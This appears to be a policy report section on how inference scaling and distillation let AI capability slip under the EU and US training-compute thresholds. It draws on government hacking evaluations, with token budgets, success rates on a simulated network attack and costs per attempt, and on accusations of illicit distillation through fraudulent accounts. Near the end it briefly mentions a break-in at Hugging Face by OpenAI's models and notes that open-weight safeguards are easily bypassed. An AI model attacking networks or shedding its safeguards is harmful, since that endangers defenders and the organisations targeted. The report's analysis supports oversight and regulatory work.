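Even if longer computation at run time can replace only one order of magnitude of training computation, that matters for models just below a threshold. At these rates, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, like DeepSeek-V3, would need to generate only about four or five times as many tokens to match a model trained at the European threshold with equally good methods.

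### What the hacking tests found

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit per attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point took more additional tokens than the last.

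AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the leading models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, this 20-fold increase in tokens would have the same effect as roughly ten times as much training compute, if that rate holds for hacking.

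AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Along with the time horizons, the table gives results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports AISI's joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

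| Models | Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, mid-2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 2.5 million | Time horizon of about 2 hours |
| Leading models, mid-2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 50 million | Time horizon of about 14 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 100 million | 22 steps on average, completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
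| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | 100 million | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 100 million | 17 steps on average, completed in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | The Last Ones | 100 million | 28.5 steps on average |

No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even Mythos Preview would have failed a test capped at 10 million. Some models that look like false alarms may therefore have failed only because their token budget was too small, although older models generally gain less from a larger one. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

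These results show that run-time compute reveals dangerous abilities, but most of the models tested were probably already above the European threshold. The open-weight models are a better test of whether inference can raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. The models performed differently even with equal budgets, much as Ruiloba Portilla's analysis would suggest.

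Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to release as an open-weight model in July, is harder to classify. Two government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. That capability is serious enough that Kimi K3 arguably belongs with the eight dangerous models counted earlier. Its training compute might have been below the European threshold, since its predecessor, Kimi K2, took only about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, but K3 could have taken far more.

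Repeated attempts make a model like this more dangerous than its average score suggests. If its true success rate is 10%, it has a 34% chance of completing the attack at least once in four attempts, slightly higher than the first version of Mythos Preview's success rate on a single attempt. The 10% estimate is very rough because it rests on one success in ten attempts. On a network with active defenders, the failed attempts might also reveal the attacker.

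The effect of extra compute on other dangers is less clear. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On the separate hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. There is little basis for applying the hacking results to biological weapons, because none of the seven benchmarks measured help with them.

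### Whether the cost limits the danger

The usual reply is that heavy inference is too expensive for most people. Ord points out in his February essay that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Someone who stole the model's parameters or downloaded an open-weight model would still have to pay for the computation. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that developers would find it economical to avoid a threshold this way.

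This argument is sound for widespread use, where large operators with many chips have the advantage, but much weaker for a criminal who needs only one success. In AISI's tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. If Kimi K3 cost as much to run as GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost about $460.

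Ord made the same concession in his October report. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon needs a model to perform well on only a few tasks, and inference scaling increases the number of models that can. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many data centres, so governments can't rely on watching the largest ones.

The cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability is also falling, by a factor of 73 a year in Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate and 27 in a weighted average that excludes one outlying group. Even at the slower rate, $460 of computation would cost about $17 a year later.

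### How the laws treat inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed three training-compute regimes: the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, which has no statutory force. It found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The survey leaves out California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, so ordinary use of a finished model seems to fall outside its total too.

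The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, according to Ord. But this applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class, so it can improve the tests on models above the threshold but cannot bring in models below it. To cover those, the Commission would have to use its power to designate individual models, and AISI's results suggest that it should look at tests with large token budgets before deciding.

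Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would be fairly easy to add to the Code of Practice. But a limit on each call wouldn't stop someone from making thousands of calls, so the tests would also need to cover repeated attempts and teams of agents.

Other rules could apply to the companies that run models for customers. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Controls at a cloud provider also don't work when people run open-weight models on their own hardware, so protection is weakest for models below the threshold that are free to download.

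## Whether distillation puts dangerous capability below the thresholds

Distillation lets a developer copy much of a strong model's ability without repeating its training. The copy's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the original, so the copy can fall below a threshold that the original exceeded. American companies and security agencies accuse several Chinese developers of using distillation to improve their models, and those developers release many of the open-weight models that anyone can run.

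### How a student learns from a teacher

The stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. A typical procedure is:

1. The developer pretrains a small model or downloads one.
2. It collects tasks in the areas where the student should improve.
3. The teacher completes the tasks, often writing out its reasoning.
4. The developer discards answers that fail a check, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems.
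5. The student trains on the rest, learning to predict the teacher's text token by token.

A developer with full access to the teacher can also use its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. Logits carry more information than the text because they also show how likely the teacher was to produce each of the other tokens. A company that only buys access to a rival's closed model usually has to work from the text.

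Epoch AI lists three sources of compute behind a student:

full compute = student's training + teacher's training + teacher's production of answers or logits

Laws usually count only the compute used to train the student model, which can leave out nearly all the compute used to train the teacher and student together. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

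### The small versions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six small students together with R1 in January 2025. It made them by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One student began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14.7 billion parameters and had learned from 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.47 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student read each one twice, distillation added only

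6 × (1.47 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP

The table compares the results that DeepSeek reported on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Training compute | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 3.5 to 3.9 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
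| 32-billion model with reinforcement learning instead | At least 3.5 × 10^24 | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The 14-billion student came within about ten points of its teacher in mathematics with less than half the compute. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion model (last row), and it scored far worse than the distilled version, so the model learned more from the teacher's examples than from its own practice. Both students fell further behind the teacher on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

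R1 was itself below both thresholds, so this example shows distillation transferring capability, but not from a model above a threshold to one below it. Meta's Llama 4 comes closer to that case. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and medium versions from a larger model, Behemoth, which was still unreleased when they came out. By Meta's figures, Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and a training set of about 30 trillion tokens, while the medium version, Maverick, had 17 billion and about 22 trillion. The formula gives about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, above the European threshold, and about 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick, below it.

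### What the laws count

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards a student model's total, but the compute used to train its teacher does not. For text, the amount that counts is tiny. Generating the 4 billion tokens in the R1 example would have taken about 3 × 10^20 operations, or a few times that including the discarded answers.

Logits can cost much more. If Behemoth had scored all of Maverick's training text separately, the work would have taken

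2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That alone is more than the European threshold, though it isn't obvious that logits count as synthetic data. Meta avoided most of this computation by reusing predictions that Behemoth made during its own training, which the guidelines would presumably exempt.

The Commission's rule on modifications also helps companies that distil into somebody else's model. They take on a developer's duties only if they use at least a third of the model's original training compute. For DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, which was built on a Qwen model, that threshold was about 5 × 10^23 operations, and DeepSeek used roughly a thousandth of that.

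California's SB 53 seems to leave the same gap. It counts the compute a developer uses for later modifications along with that of the original training run, but a student model trained on the answers of another company's model is not a modified version of that model. The law would cover the student only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

New York came closest to closing the gap. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. That amount would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the clause worked roughly like a second, much lower threshold. But it applied only if the teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. The clause would not have covered a student of one of the many 2026 Claude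 models below 10^26. New York has since amended the act to align it more closely with California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and the distillation clause may not have survived.

Pistillo and Villalobos had described the problem in December 2024, before the Commission published its guidelines. They found that neither the American executive order nor the EU's AI Act addressed distillation, and they worried about a developer that trains a large teacher, never puts it on the market and sells only the student. They propose two remedies:

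- regulate every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute
- divide the threshold by ten for any model trained with distillation, which gives 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU

The factor of ten is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but compute also depends on how much text a student is trained on. In their examples, the reduction in compute ranges from 60%, or a factor of 2.5, to a factor of 50.

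Both remedies also depend on developers disclosing that they used distillation. Regulating a distilled model by its teacher would work for Meta, which announced what it had done, but a company that secretly collected a rival's answers would have to admit it to comply. A tenfold lower threshold for distilled models would have covered the Chinese models of 2024 to 2026 whose compute is known, since they took between 3 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations, but only if their developers admitted to using distillation. A European threshold of 10^24 for all models would not depend on that admission, but it would produce many more false alarms.

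### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in June. By September, Anthropic attributed far more traffic to Alibaba, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ.

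| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

(The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.)

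Anthropic gives fairly specific grounds for blaming these companies. It says it linked the accounts through internet addresses and request data, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which a student model needs for training. They also asked Claude to grade answers, using it as a reward model. But outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the underlying logs.

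Others have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models: the four that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.ai. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agencies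 also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-owned Global Times published Chen and Zhang's article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back its Chinese competitors. He is right about the industry, since American laboratories distil their own models all the time, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

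The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more evenly balanced. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China denied the accusation, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that some researchers said evidence was lacking and pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

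### How much the students gained

There is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese developers collected a lot of output from American models, though most of it comes from parties with an interest in the matter. Anthropic goes further and claims that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. It has published no measurement of this, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The claim could be tested by training the same base model with and without Claude's answers, but nobody seems to have published such a test for Kimi, Qwen or GLM.

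About 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve the R1 students, which gives a rough sense of what gains are plausible. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly collected several times that number or more, so they could have gained a lot. DeepSeek allegedly collected 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the number used for the R1 students. But the R1 students started far behind their teacher, and a model that is already strong has less to learn from each example.

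Counting the teacher's output would not have brought these models to regulators' attention. Suppose each of the 151 million answers had 2,000 tokens, and that Claude used 450 billion parameters for each token, as Nesov guesses for the Opus 4 series. Writing them took

2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (3.0 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than 3% of the European threshold.

Distillation probably spreads some dangerous capabilities more easily than others. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic work, which are also skills a hacking agent needs. A student learns much less about biological weapons from a teacher whose classifiers block those answers. Anthropic also argues that models distilled illicitly are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. This seems right, since a developer that wants useful answers has little reason to train on refusals.

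### How far behind the open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models is easier to measure than its cause. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by finding the first public closed model that reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

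Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. In the October 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart report index scores of 160 for GLM 5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October. They add that some scores are based on only a few tests.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
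|---|---|---|---|
| General index, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| General index, at release | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| British hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM 5.3 (October 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Simulated network attack completed at least once | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 3 months |

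AISI found that the lag on its hacking tests was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was more reserved about GLM-5.2. It said the model was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A short lag doesn't prove that a developer used distillation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and Meta had the money and chips to catch up by itself. Developers can also catch up legitimately by using published methods and better algorithms, so stopping illicit distillation would probably lengthen the lag but not prevent them from catching up.

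### How much warning a threshold gives

Suppose a threshold catches the first model with a dangerous ability and a copy later appears below the threshold. Defenders then have roughly

warning = notice before the first model's release + lag until an open-weight copy

Mythos Preview gives some idea of how long open-weight models take to catch up. Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview about three months later, though less reliably. On Epoch AI's broader index, no open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview after six months. If open-weight models follow GPT-6 Astra with the same lag, one might match its hacking ability between December 2026 and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and one good or bad release could shift the dates by months.

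Notification before release can add to this, since the EU's duty to notify may apply well before training ends. Raschka also points out that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release anything.

A few months' warning is useful for repairing software, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. But published repairs can also help attackers, as they did in a Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3 (Lee, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026), so a warning helps most when people install updates quickly. A few months would be much less useful against a biological weapon, because new vaccines and drugs usually take longer to develop and distribute.

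The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that shorter lags leave defenders less time, and that users can easily bypass an open-weight model's safeguards. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

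The centre's report doesn't show that distillation made those models dangerous, and some of the attackers relied on resold access instead. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in that period involved the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

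A threshold that covers only the first model with a dangerous capability can't contain that capability once open-weight copies follow. To contain it, governments would have to examine the open-weight successors before release, including those trained with little compute. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk review reportedly covers only certain closed models so far.
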